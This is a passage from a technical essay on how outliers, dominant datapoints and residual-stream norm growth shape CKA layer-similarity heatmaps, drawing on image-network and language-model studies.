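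CKA with an RBF kernel also fell below 0.2 at the usual kernel widths. It stayed high only with a very narrow kernel, which they found much less informative because it captures little beyond each point's closest neighbours. An RBF kernel limits the damage from one distant input, since only that input's row and column of the table can change. It gives much less protection when a whole group moves, so the RBF heatmap in *CAST* could still be affected.

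### A single outlier

In the extreme case, $S$ contains one point. Centering makes it equivalent to move every other point away from it or to move that point away from the others, so this case describes an outlier. With $n$ inputs, $\rho/(1-\rho)$ becomes $1/(n-1)$. If there are 10,000 inputs, the outlier started at a typical distance from the center and the participation ratio is 50, the limit is

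$$\frac{1}{9{,}999}\times 1\times\sqrt{50} \approx 0.0007$$

Two layers can therefore agree on the relative positions of 9,999 inputs out of 10,000 and still score almost zero.

The limit does not specify how far the outlier has to move. If $r$ is the typical length of an activation vector, an outlier at distance $c$ adds roughly $c^2$ to a total of $nr^2$, so its component's share of the variance is about $c^2/(c^2+nr^2)$. This share reaches one half when $c = r\sqrt{n}$, which for 10,000 inputs is about 100 times the typical length. In the earlier illustration, a component with half the variance in only one of the layers reduced the score to 0.14.

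A factor of 100 is a lot for one image, and when Davari and colleagues moved single points in a trained image network, they did need a relatively large distance to get low scores. The requirement drops quickly for groups and small samples:

- If 100 of the 10,000 inputs move together, each needs only about 10 times the typical length. The dominant datapoints that Nguyen and colleagues found in image networks form groups of this sort.
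- With 32 rows, as in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, one row about six times the typical length is enough.

The theorem compares a set of points with an altered copy of itself, so it explains low scores and boundaries. The component formula explains high scores and blocks. If the same input is an extreme outlier in two layers, the first component in each layer separates that input from all the others, and the score between the layers approaches 1. This happens even if the outlier points in a different direction in each layer and the other inputs are arranged completely differently. If a different input becomes the outlier at the next layer, the score drops to nearly zero.

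### Why the shift may not affect the next layer

A change in the representation matters to the network only if it changes what later layers compute. In an ordinary layer, each neuron begins by taking the dot product of its input $x$ with a weight vector $u$. Shifting the input gives

$$(x + c\vec{v})\cdot u = x\cdot u + c\,(\vec{v}\cdot u)$$

If $\vec{v}$ is orthogonal to $u$, the last term is zero however large $c$ is. If this holds for every neuron in the next layer, the shift is eliminated there and doesn't affect the output. CKA between the original and shifted activations could still be close to zero.

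Davari and colleagues also showed that a shift can preserve the separation between classes. They recorded activations for 10,000 training images from the last layer before an image classifier's output, and fitted a linear classifier that separated the classes with about 91% accuracy. They then moved all of one class's activations in a direction that crossed none of the linear classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted activations quickly dropped to 0, although the same linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of the images correctly in both sets.

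The argument is weaker for transformers. A transformer layer normally rescales each token's vector before using it, so an enormous component along $\vec{v}$ would shrink the token's other components, even if no weight vector overlapped with $\vec{v}$. The residual stream would also carry the component forward, so every later layer would have to be insensitive to it for the shift to be harmless. The theorem therefore shows that a harmless shift is possible, but whether a given shift is harmless has to be checked separately. Davari and colleagues accept that some of these transformations may never arise in many applications, though a shift of this kind emerged without being specified when they trained a network to alter its own heatmap.

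Other harmless changes can lower the score too. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two representations can support the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero, and that duplicating features alone can cause this. Suppose two layers carry the same two uncorrelated features with equal variance. If the first layer has $m$ copies of feature one, the second has $m$ copies of feature two, and each has one copy of the other feature, the score is $2m/(m^2+1)$. The score is 1 when $m=1$, 0.20 when $m=10$ and 0.02 when $m=100$, although each layer still contains both features.

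Task-irrelevant noise has a similar effect without creating a dominant component. An appendix to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a limit on CKA between two representations that are identical except for heavy noise spread over many dimensions of one of them. The limit is roughly $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions that the useful signal occupies and $P$ is the number of rows. With ten signal dimensions and 1,000 rows, it is about 0.1. A boundary can therefore form without a dominant component, and finding no such component on either side doesn't establish a change of stage.

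### A wrong score or a wrong reading?

Defenders of CKA can reasonably reply that a direction with most of the variance is part of the representation, and probably an important part. On this view, two layers that share the direction are similar, and a measure that scores them as similar is working correctly.

Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons to take high-variance directions seriously. In linear models, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so scale affects what a network learns. Euclidean distances between activations also depend mainly on the large components, and these distances are useful in practice, for example in transferring the style of one image to another.

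Harvey and colleagues link CKA more directly to function. Suppose a downstream unit is fit to a target $z$, with one number for each input, by taking a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with a penalty on large weights. Under the penalty they chose, the unit's best output is proportional to $Kz$. If this is done in two layers for the same random targets, the average agreement between the two outputs, after normalization, is exactly linear CKA.

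This is a real functional meaning, but it is narrower than "the layers do the same job". Multiplying by $K$ amplifies each part of the target by the variance of the matching component. If one component has 90% of the variance and fifty have 0.2% each, the large one is amplified 450 times as much as any small one. A trained network's task is not a random target, and the network can put large weights on the small components if its task depends on them. In one case where this matters, Cloos and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its CKA with recordings from monkeys that had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even with the score near its maximum, a decoder identified the attended feature less accurately from the synthetic data than from the recordings.

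A wrong CKA score is a different problem from a wrong interpretation of the score. A score is wrong when it misstates the similarity that CKA is supposed to measure. For example, having too few samples inflates the score, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses. This is an estimation error, which a better estimator can fix.

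A dominant component usually leads people to misinterpret a correct score. The two layers do share the component, and the score correctly reflects its large variance, but this doesn't show that the layers perform the same computation. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the blocks in their image networks to "real and simple dataset statistics" such as background colour, rather than to noise. Those blocks accurately reflect something the layers share, but a shared response to blue backgrounds is a poor reason to call a dozen layers one stage. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that CKA and related measures concern what a linear readout can recover, and that nobody intended them to establish that two systems use the same mechanism.

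The defenders' reply therefore works as a defence of CKA, but it doesn't justify inferring stages from blocks. That inference would need evidence that the layers in a block use the dominant component for a common purpose. If they do, removing the component before computing CKA would remove what makes the layers a stage. The component's share of the variance can't show whether they do, because a component with 90% of the variance could be essential to the next layer or have no effect on it.

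## What growing norms and accumulated layer outputs predict without stages

A transformer's residual stream usually grows in length, or norm, from layer to layer. Linear CKA ignores any scale factor that applies to a whole layer, so uniform growth can't create a block or a boundary.

Growth can also affect the heatmap if some tokens or directions grow faster than the rest, or if each layer's output becomes small relative to the residual stream it is added to.

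A small difference in growth rates is enough to produce the first effect. Suppose a layer has 51 components with equal variance, and every later layer stretches one of them by 10% more than the others. The component formula gives a similarity of 0.29 between layers 0 and 20, and 0.99 between layers 20 and 40. A late block appears even though every layer applies the same stretch, because the stretched component's share of the variance rises from 2% at layer 0 to 48% at layer 20 and 98% at layer 40. The activations of single tokens can grow much more abruptly. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that a few tokens' activations jump several hundredfold at one layer.

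### A network with no stages

The second effect needs a null baseline, meaning the heatmap to expect if the network has no stages. Imagine a residual network in which every layer adds an update of the same size, unrelated to all the earlier ones. The stream after layer $i$ is

$$h_i = f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_i$$

If each update has length 1, the squared lengths add up, because the dot products between unrelated updates average zero. The stream's length is therefore $\sqrt{i}$, as Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) derive in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*. Layers $i$ and $j$, with $i<j$, have the first $i$ updates in common, so their dot product is $i$ and their cosine is

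$$\cos(h_i,h_j) = \frac{i}{\sqrt{i}\,\sqrt{j}} = \sqrt{\frac{i}{j}}$$

CKA also depends on whether the updates use the same directions. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, work out the case in which they do. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of one update, which records how its dimensions vary together across inputs. The covariance of layer $i$ is then $i\Sigma$, that of layer $j$ is $j\Sigma$, and the covariance between the two layers is $i\Sigma$. Written in terms of covariances, linear CKA is

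$$\mathrm{CKA}(h_i,h_j) = \frac{\lVert i\Sigma\rVert_F^2}{\lVert i\Sigma\rVert_F\,\lVert j\Sigma\rVert_F} = \frac{i}{j}$$

If each layer instead writes into its own directions, the updates' Gram matrices add up and CKA equals $\sqrt{i/j}$, the same as the cosine. CKA is lower when layers share directions because later updates interfere with the pattern that earlier ones left.

| Layers | Cosine, and CKA with separate directions | CKA with shared directions |
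| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 12 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 20 and 30 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 31 and 32 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Layers 20 and 30 are as far apart as layers 2 and 12, but they look much more alike because most of what layer 30 contains was already there by layer 20. The heatmap therefore shows a band of high similarity that widens with depth. With shared directions, layer 4 scores at least 0.8 with only one later layer, while layer 24 does with six. In a 32-layer network, the last seven layers (or the last twelve if the directions are separate) all score above 0.8 with one another, which looks like a late block with a gradual edge.

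The row-by-row transition score from *Surfing the Activation Wave* can also be misleading under the baseline. For 32 layers with shared directions, the score is 0.93 between layers 1 and 2, 0.22 between layers 16 and 17, and 0.11 at the last step. A researcher who looked for the largest peak would place a boundary right after the first layer, even though the network has no stages.

### Inserting measured growth rates

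Equal-sized updates make the stream grow ever more slowly in relative terms. Suppose instead that the updates are unrelated but grow with depth, so that the stream's length increases by a constant factor $g$ at each layer. Then, once the growth is well under way,

$$\cos(h_i,h_j) \approx g^{-(j-i)}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA}(h_i,h_j) \approx g^{-2(j-i)}$$

whether or not the updates share directions. The scores now depend only on the distance between the layers, so the band has the same width everywhere and there is no late block. Faster growth also makes neighbouring layers less alike, since an unrelated update has to be large to lengthen the stream much.

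Heimersheim and Turner (2023) documented this kind of growth in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or almost fivefold in total. They excluded the end-of-text token at the start of each prompt, which followed a different curve. Many other models also had long phases of exponential growth, but in some models from EleutherAI, the group that trained Pythia, the norm shrank in places. More recently, Dhor and Chen (2026) reported average rates for three models in *Intrinsic Structure*, over the layers they analysed. With these rates, the formulas predict the following scores for layers five apart:

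| Model | Growth per layer | Cosine | CKA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL | 1.045 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.077 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 small | 1.111 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.326 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

These predictions are probably too low for GPT2-XL. Heimersheim and Turner found that adding unrelated vectors of the measured sizes would produce far less growth than they observed, so the updates must partly point along the existing stream. Such updates lengthen the stream while changing its direction less than unrelated vectors would. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) think this is natural, because each layer computes its update from the stream itself. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, they report norms up to 120 times larger in standard networks than in an architecture they designed to prevent the growth.

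A single average rate can also hide how growth varies across layers. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) measured Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters while they generated reasoning text. The norm stayed fairly stable through the first three-quarters of the layers and rose sharply in the last quarter. The average rate of 1.326 for Qwen3-8B-Base is therefore a poor guide to any particular part of that network. If the updates were unrelated, a late surge in the norm would make the final layers less alike.

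Llama 3.1 70B has a different profile. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared each layer's update with the residual stream on ten grade-school maths problems. The relative size of the updates was fairly steady in the first half, fell sharply around the middle, and recovered only in the last few layers. At about the same depth, the updates switched from mostly pointing against the stream to mostly pointing along it. Smaller updates relative to the accumulated stream would make the second half look like a block, but the smooth baseline doesn't explain the change in the middle.

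### How far real networks depart from the baseline

The assumption about update size fits the measurements well on average. In the equal-sized baseline, layer $i$'s update is $1/\sqrt{i}$ times as long as the stream. This ratio averages 0.47 over 12 layers, 0.28 over 40 and 0.23 over 64. Gahtan and colleagues measured 0.54 in the 12-layer Pythia-160M, 0.29 in the 40-layer OLMo-2-13B and 0.18 in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B.

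The assumption that the updates are unrelated fits the evidence less well. In the OPT language models, *Deja Vu* (2023) found that an update and the stream it is added to have a cosine close to 0, and that neighbouring layers look alike because the stream has a much larger norm than the update. But the baseline also requires the updates to be unrelated to one another, and Gahtan and colleagues found average CKA values between 0.60 and 0.85 for successive updates in six models.

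*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this, as it reports typically large angles between neighbouring updates in Pythia-410m. Both findings can be true. If layer 2 writes exactly the same information as layer 1 but in directions at right angles to it, CKA between the two updates is still 1. CKA between the stream after layer 1 and the stream after layer 2 is also 1, although the cosine is only 0.71. The baseline for CKA therefore needs updates that arrange the inputs in unrelated ways, which updates at right angles may not do.

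Gahtan and colleagues tested the baseline on sixteen language models, using 10,000 text passages and averaging each layer's activations over the tokens of a passage. They summarized each model by an "effective depth", which works out as 1 divided by the average of all the entries in its layer-similarity matrix. Converted back to averages, their results for five models are:

| Model | Layers | Baseline, shared directions | Measured | Measured with normalized tokens |
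| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.78 |

Fifteen of the sixteen models had more similar layers than the baseline predicts, and all sixteen did once the researchers normalized each token before averaging. Some of the excess depends on the baseline. With separate directions, the expected average would be 0.68 at both depths. The raw average for Llama-3.1-8B is also 0.68, but this seems to be a coincidence, because normalization raises the model's average well above that.

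Using measured update sizes instead of equal ones didn't close the gap between predicted and measured layer similarity in any of the sixteen models. When Gahtan and colleagues also included the measured similarity between updates, they predicted more similarity between layers than the models have. So similarity between updates accounts for most of the excess, but a simple formula that uses only the updates' sizes and average similarity misses some of the variation between layers.

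The similarity doesn't have to come from training either. With random weights, the average similarity between layers was 0.90 for Llama-3.1-8B's architecture and 0.67 for Qwen3.5-4B's. The layers of an untrained network can be even more alike than those of its trained version.

An experiment by Gahtan and colleagues supports accumulation as a cause of high similarity between layers. They trained small 12-layer language models in which the residual stream was multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ before each sublayer's output was added. The average similarity was 0.89 with the usual $\gamma=1$, almost the same with $\gamma=0.75$, and 0.31 with $\gamma=0.25$. The models with $\gamma$ at 0.5 or below failed to train properly, which makes the comparison less clean, but the difference in similarity was already visible at initialization.

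### Raw and normalized heatmaps

Most current language models use a pre-norm design. Each sublayer rescales every token's vector to a standard length, computes an update from the result, and adds it to the unscaled stream. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that the computation therefore depends much more on the stream's direction at each token than on its length.

A raw heatmap compares the streams as the network stores them, and tokens with long vectors dominate the comparison. Normalizing each token's vector first gives a better idea of whether two layers receive similar inputs. If one token's vector became a hundred times longer between two layers and nothing else changed, the raw similarity score could drop sharply, while the normalized score would be exactly 1.

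The raw lengths still matter because, as Figliolia and Millidge note, the same update can turn a short stream substantially and barely affect a long one. Normalization removes the length from a layer's input, even though the layer's output has to match it. The raw heatmap is therefore useful for judging how much a layer changed the stream, and the normalized heatmap for judging what input the next layer receives.

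The normalized stream only approximates the next layer's input, because most models then multiply each dimension by a learned gain. *LayerRoPE* (2026) shows that these gains change in both size and direction with depth, so two layers could receive the same normalized stream and still weight its dimensions differently.

Normalization does not remove the effect of accumulation either. The baseline's $\sqrt{i/j}$ is a cosine, which ignores vector length, so the widening band would still appear in a normalized heatmap. Normalization raised Llama-3.1-8B's average similarity from 0.68 to 0.88. A block that remains after normalization is less likely to come from a few tokens with very large norms, but it could still come from layers that share most of their accumulated sum.

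### Where accumulation stops being an explanation

A smooth band is weak evidence for stages, since accumulated layer outputs would produce one even without them. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) found that cosine similarity in a small vision transformer rises steadily towards the diagonal and that distant layers are almost orthogonal. The equal-sized baseline also predicts a late region of high similarity with no clear edge.

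For Pythia-410m, the baseline predicts that the angle between the streams after consecutive layers shrinks from 45° for layers 1 and 2 to about 13° by layer 20. Liu and colleagues instead measured fairly even angles of roughly 26° through the middle of the model, and angles close to 90° at the first and last layers. The jump at the end is the opposite of what accumulation alone would cause, because late updates should have the least effect. This jump fits the separate last layer that Brown and colleagues found in a larger Pythia model.

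A sharp boundary in the middle is even harder to produce. In the masked diffusion model that Miele and colleagues studied, CKA between layers 5 and 6 was 0.162, whereas the baseline gives 0.83 with shared directions and 0.91 with separate ones. To lower the score that far through an unrelated update with the same spread of directions, layer 6 would have to add a vector about 2.3 times as long as the entire stream. Within the block after the boundary, layers 6–12, the baseline predicts an average CKA of 0.75 to 0.86, but the measured average was 0.998. These results rule out gradual accumulation in this model, though a dominant component that appears at layer 6 remains possible.

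Gahtan and colleagues compared one average per model with the baseline, and an average can't show whether a matrix contains a band or blocks. Researchers who have read language-model heatmaps as showing stages don't seem to have compared any of them cell by cell with such a baseline. They would need little beyond the activations they already recorded, because subtracting each layer's stream from the next layer's gives the updates, and the sizes and similarities can be computed from those.

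## Experiments on image networks that make blocks appear and disappear

In two studies, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith tested the possible causes of blocks in image networks. They varied the network's size, the amount of training data, the images used for the comparison and the training method, and checked when blocks appeared. These studies are still the clearest evidence of what causes blocks.

### Larger networks and smaller training sets

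In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photos in 10 and 100 classes. They varied the depth from 32 to 164 layers at the standard width, and up to 224 layers on CIFAR-100. They also trained networks of 14 to 38 layers at up to ten times that width. They trained ten copies of each design from different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of training images. They computed CKA with an unbiased estimator, so too few samples probably didn't cause the blocks.

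The small networks produced the usual checkerboard. As the networks grew deeper or wider, a large block appeared, mostly in the later two-thirds of the layers. For example, ResNet-110 had a block, but ResNet-44 did not. At a depth of 38, a network with ten times the standard width had a block, but one with twice the standard width did not.

Wide networks still had blocks when the researchers removed the skip connections. Accumulation in a residual stream can raise similarity between layers, but these blocks can form without it. The researchers couldn't usefully run this test on deep networks, which train poorly without skip connections.

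The researchers then kept the architectures fixed and reduced the amount of training data. Blocks now appeared in narrower and shallower networks, which suggests that they depend on a network's capacity relative to the size of its training set. Task difficulty probably matters too. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, and standard-width networks trained on it had to be deeper before a block appeared.

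The extra capacity brought little benefit at these depths. Going from 110 to 164 layers changed accuracy from 94.3% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.0% to 73.9% on CIFAR-100.

*Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks* (Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis, 2021) used a different similarity measure. It described each image's activations as a weighted sum of a few other images' activations, then used CKA to compare the resulting tables of weights. On CIFAR-10, blocks again became clearer with greater depth and with less training data, but width made little difference. Networks with 64 layers and 2, 6 or 10 times the standard width all had three blocks. These blocks may simply follow the architecture, because networks of this type usually process images at three successive resolutions.

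### Subtracting the first component

Nguyen and colleagues found that the first principal component explained most of the variance in the layers that formed a block. A map comparing only the first components of each pair of layers looked much like the CKA heatmap. When they subtracted the first component from each layer's recorded activations and recomputed CKA, the block nearly disappeared.

The same subtraction barely changed the heatmaps of networks without blocks, which shows that removing a component doesn't destroy similarity between layers in general. Among copies of the same architecture, the component accounted for a larger share of the variance in those with a block.

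To test whether the layers in a block just pass their input along, the researchers measured how often each layer's activation function set negative values to zero. This happened about as often inside the block as outside, so the layers in the block were still applying nonlinear transformations.

The subtraction test explains the heatmap, but it can't show whether the network needs the component, because the researchers subtracted it only from the recordings and didn't change the network itself.

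In two copies of a large network trained from different seeds, the layers outside the block had some similarity across copies, but the layers inside it were highly dissimilar. Every copy had a large component that persisted through many layers, but the component differed between copies. This is puzzling, because if the component captured something important about the images, all the copies should have learned the same one.

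### A few images with the same background

The follow-up study, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, examined where individual images fall along the first component. In networks with a block, Nguyen and colleagues found two separate groups. Most images had values near the median, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger. These dominant datapoints were the same images throughout the block. Networks without a block had only one group, and the most extreme images differed between layers.

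The dominant images in each network looked alike. In one copy of ResNet-164 they all had blue backgrounds, and in another, trained from a different seed, they all had white ones. In networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a collection of microscope images of tissue, they shared clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots. This explains the differences between seeds, since each copy responds strongly to some simple visual property that varies with the training run.

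To test whether these images caused the block, the researchers removed images from the test set used to compute CKA, without changing the network. They ranked the images by their values along the first component of one layer. Removing the top 10% eliminated the block in all three copies of ResNet-164 they examined, and removing the top 1% was enough in one of them.

Using fewer images does not by itself explain why the block disappears. Removing a random 10% would leave about nine-tenths of the dominant images, so the block should survive according to the component formula.

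A rough calculation shows why the number to remove can differ so much. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the images all lie in one direction, at a distance $r$ times the typical spread of the other images. Their component's share of the variance is then about

$$s = \frac{f(1-f)\,r^2}{f(1-f)\,r^2 + 1}$$

In random samples of 128 images, the researchers counted 14 dominant images for a wide ResNet-38 and 2 for a ResNet-164. For the component to hold 90% of the variance, the dominant images would need to lie out at about 10 times the typical spread for the ResNet-38 and about 24 times for the ResNet-164.

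If the dominant images are all equally far out, removing the most extreme 1% of all the images lowers the share from 90% only to 89% in the first case, and to 77% in the second. So the copy in which removing 1% was enough probably had nearly all of its dominant images within that 1%. A block that persists after one or two outliers are removed may therefore still be caused by dominant datapoints.

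The removal experiment is the best evidence against reading these blocks as stages. Removing 10% of the test images from the comparison makes the block disappear, but it doesn't change the layers' computations on the other 90%, because a trained image classifier normally processes each image separately.

Results with other test images fit this explanation. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 kept their blocks when tested on distorted CIFAR-10 images or CIFAR-100 images, but tissue images produced very different heatmaps.

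### Solid colours

Images with blue backgrounds may share other features, such as planes or birds. To isolate the colour, Nguyen and colleagues filled each image with the colour of its top-left pixel. In the copy of ResNet-164 with blue dominant images, the solid blue images produced even larger activations than the photos they came from, while solid white images produced much smaller ones. The copy with white dominant images showed the opposite pattern. Solid green had no strong effect on either.

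A plain blue square has no object to recognize, so the large activations must come from the colour. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the block represents an advanced step in recognizing objects.

*Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023) suggests a plausible reason why a network would respond so strongly to a background, although it did not study CKA or blocks. Early in training, a network can't distinguish a plane from a bird, but it can detect sky, which is a useful clue that the picture shows a plane. Training therefore amplifies the response to sky. When Rosenfeld and Risteski ran a solid sky-coloured image through a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-10, the network's activations grew rapidly at first, then slowly shrank as it came to rely on other features.

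The groups of influential images also changed with the architecture and training settings, which is at least consistent with different seeds producing different dominant images.

### The same block with different contents

The block appears early in training. In one ResNet-110, Nguyen and colleagues found that the first component began to account for most of the variance after about 30 training steps, less than a tenth of the first pass through the data. In the network they track in most detail, some structure was visible after the first of 300 passes, and the heatmap changed little after the twentieth.

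The representations behind the heatmap took much longer to settle. For roughly the first half of training, the layers in the block were quite dissimilar to the same layers in the finished network, and the dominant images kept changing. In a ResNet-164, one image that was dominant at the end of training did not produce especially large activations at passes 120 and 240, when the network's representations also differed sharply from their final form.

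Two heatmaps with the same block can therefore reflect different images and different visual properties. Similarly shaped heatmaps from two points in training, or from two seeds, aren't enough to show that the layers represent the same things. Comparing the two networks directly with CKA is more informative, and here it revealed the difference.

### Linear, cosine and RBF kernels

Some kernels might seem unaffected by a few very large activations. Nguyen and colleagues compared the linear kernel (the dot product), the RBF kernel and the cosine kernel, which ignores the length of each activation vector. They tried six widths for the RBF kernel, from 0.2 to 10 times the median distance between images.

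A small invented example shows how the kernels treat dominant images. Let A = (20, 0) and B = (30, 0) be dominant images, and let C = (0, 2) and D = (1, 2) be ordinary ones. The RBF kernel has a standard deviation of 1, which is the distance between C and D.

| Pair | Linear | Cosine | RBF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B, both dominant | 600 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| C and D, both ordinary | 4 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
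| A and C, one of each | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Under the linear kernel, the values for the dominant pair are much larger than all the others. The cosine kernel removes the difference in length but still separates the images into two groups. Under the RBF kernel, a dominant image has low similarity to every other image, even another dominant one, because their lengths differ so much. The kernel tables from real networks show the same three patterns.

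The linear kernel produced particularly strong blocks, but all three kernels were sensitive to the dominant images. Ignoring vector length is therefore only a partial remedy, because the dominant images remain a distinct group if their vectors also point in an unusual direction.

For small networks, the heatmaps looked much the same with all three kernels. For large networks, they differed noticeably between kernels until the researchers removed the dominant images.

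### The heatmaps after removal

Without the dominant images, no kernel showed a long run of highly similar layers, and the differences between the kernels' heatmaps largely disappeared. The large networks now resembled small ones in both respects. About a tenth of the images were dominant in the wide ResNet-38, and removing 20% of the images gave a result only modestly different from removing 10%. This suggests that the first 10% included most of the images that affected the result.

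The remaining heatmaps still show the ordinary patterns of small ResNets, such as the checkerboard and the similarity between layers at the same image resolution. The subtraction test showed that these patterns don't depend on a dominant component.

The experiments show that the large bright square depends on a small minority of the images and can hide the more ordinary structure that the other images share. This doesn't mean that all layer similarity is an artifact.

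### Training networks without blocks

If dominant images create the block, training the network to respond less strongly to them should weaken it. Nguyen and colleagues tried several ways to do this.

The most direct test of the role of colour was to randomly alter the colours of the training images by dropping colour channels and changing brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. This reduced the blocks in large networks, which supports the explanation based on backgrounds, because a network can't rely on a particular shade of blue if the shade keeps changing.

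Three other changes were less specific:

- Shake-Shake regularization, which combines parallel branches of the network in random proportions during training, eliminated the blocks at every network size tested. It also required a different architecture with extra branches, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.
- Transfer learning, in which training starts from a network already trained on other data, weakened the blocks but did not remove them from the largest network.
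- Training on 16 images at a time instead of 128 also weakened them, especially in deep networks.

The researchers also designed a penalty aimed at the first component itself. At each training step, they estimated the share of variance $p_1$ that this component held in a layer, and added

$$\alpha\,\max(p_1 - 0.2,\; 0)$$

to the quantity that training minimizes. The penalty is zero until the component's share exceeds 20%, a threshold they based on networks without blocks. The constant $\alpha$ sets its strength. To save time, they applied it only to some layers, starting where the network first reduces the image resolution.

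The penalty eliminated the blocks, and accuracy rose slightly in all 14 reported combinations of network and training data. The table lists six of them.

| Training data | Network | Standard accuracy | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | ResNet-38, 10× width | 80.3% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-164 | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-38, 10× width | 95.7% | 95.9% |
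| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-218 | 74.1% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-38, 10× width | 80.5% | 81.1% |

The networks clearly don't need a block to classify images well, but it is less certain that the block reduced their accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues caution that any training method that removes the block may have other effects that change accuracy. They also chose $\alpha$ from three values, and this extra tuning might account for a little of the improvement. The gains were only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, and 0.6 to 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 and the reduced dataset.

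Shake-Shake, transfer learning and the penalty also made representations more similar across seeds. One would expect this if the representations differed mainly in their dominant images.

Randomness during training doesn't always weaken blocks. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) randomly skipped whole layers while training vision transformers, which are transformers that process images as patches. The more often they skipped layers, the more similar the layers became. This may be because each layer has to work with input from several different earlier layers, which is easier if those layers represent images in similar ways. If so, skipping layers strengthens blocks without relying on dominant images.

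### Are the layers in a block redundant?

The first study supported another interpretation, that the block indicates the network has more layers than it needs. For each layer, Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts an image's class from that layer's activations. The probes' accuracy rose steadily with depth in networks without a block, but hardly improved inside the block in networks that had one.

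The researchers then deleted residual blocks from the trained networks, one at a time. A ResNet consists of many residual blocks, each a small group of layers bypassed by one skip connection. (These are unrelated to blocks in a heatmap.) The researchers kept the skip connections so that activations could pass straight through. Deletions from the middle third of the network had little effect on accuracy in networks with block structure, but did more damage in networks without it. Across seeds, the size of the drop in accuracy also appeared to depend on how large and clear the block in the heatmap was.

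Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found a hint of this. When they made an image network eight times deeper by repeating its layers, more than half of the layers became very similar to the last one. The accuracy of classifiers trained on those layers followed the same pattern.

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found something similar in several kinds of image network. In a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a probe on the seventh layer reached at least 98% of the final accuracy. They call the remaining layers a "tunnel". Shorter networks trained from scratch reached similar accuracy, as long as they had at least as many layers as the part before the tunnel.

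But accuracy fell sharply when the researchers reset the tunnel layers' weights to their values before training. The layers are "redundant" only in the sense that a shorter network could do as well.

The tunnel may not be the same as the blocks in Nguyen and colleagues' networks. Its length depended on the number of classes and apparently not on the number of training images. The activations inside it also collapsed to roughly as many dimensions as there were classes, at least in the networks without skip connections. Layers that all group the images by class would have high CKA scores with each other even without any dominant images. Masarczyk and colleagues did not test whether removing dominant images would change their heatmaps, so it is unclear how much the two effects overlap.

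The layers in a block may be redundant for ordinary images even though the block's high similarity score comes from a few dominant ones. Accuracy on the whole test set depends mostly on the ordinary images. With the dominant images removed, the heatmaps show that the layers rearrange the ordinary images substantially. However, the probes suggest that this rearrangement doesn't make the classes much easier to separate, and the deletions suggest that the network can often manage without it.

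Excess capacity could plausibly cause both effects. A network that is large for its training set may have more layers than it needs and may also develop extreme responses to simple patterns. The block would then be a useful but indirect sign of redundancy.

The networks trained with the penalty could be used to test this. If deleting their layers still did little damage, redundancy could exist without a block. If it did more damage, the dominant component would seem to be part of what makes the layers redundant. Nguyen and colleagues did not report the probe or deletion experiments for these networks, although they had already trained them. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) found that high similarity between layers in language models doesn't guarantee that they are safe to remove.

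### Beyond small image datasets

These experiments used convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in images, and most of the evidence on blocks comes from small images. Nguyen and colleagues chose to study networks that were large for their training sets, as is common in medical imaging, and said that language models trained on much larger and more varied data would need separate study. The removal result for ResNet-164 comes from three training runs, although the same method worked on a wide ResNet-38.

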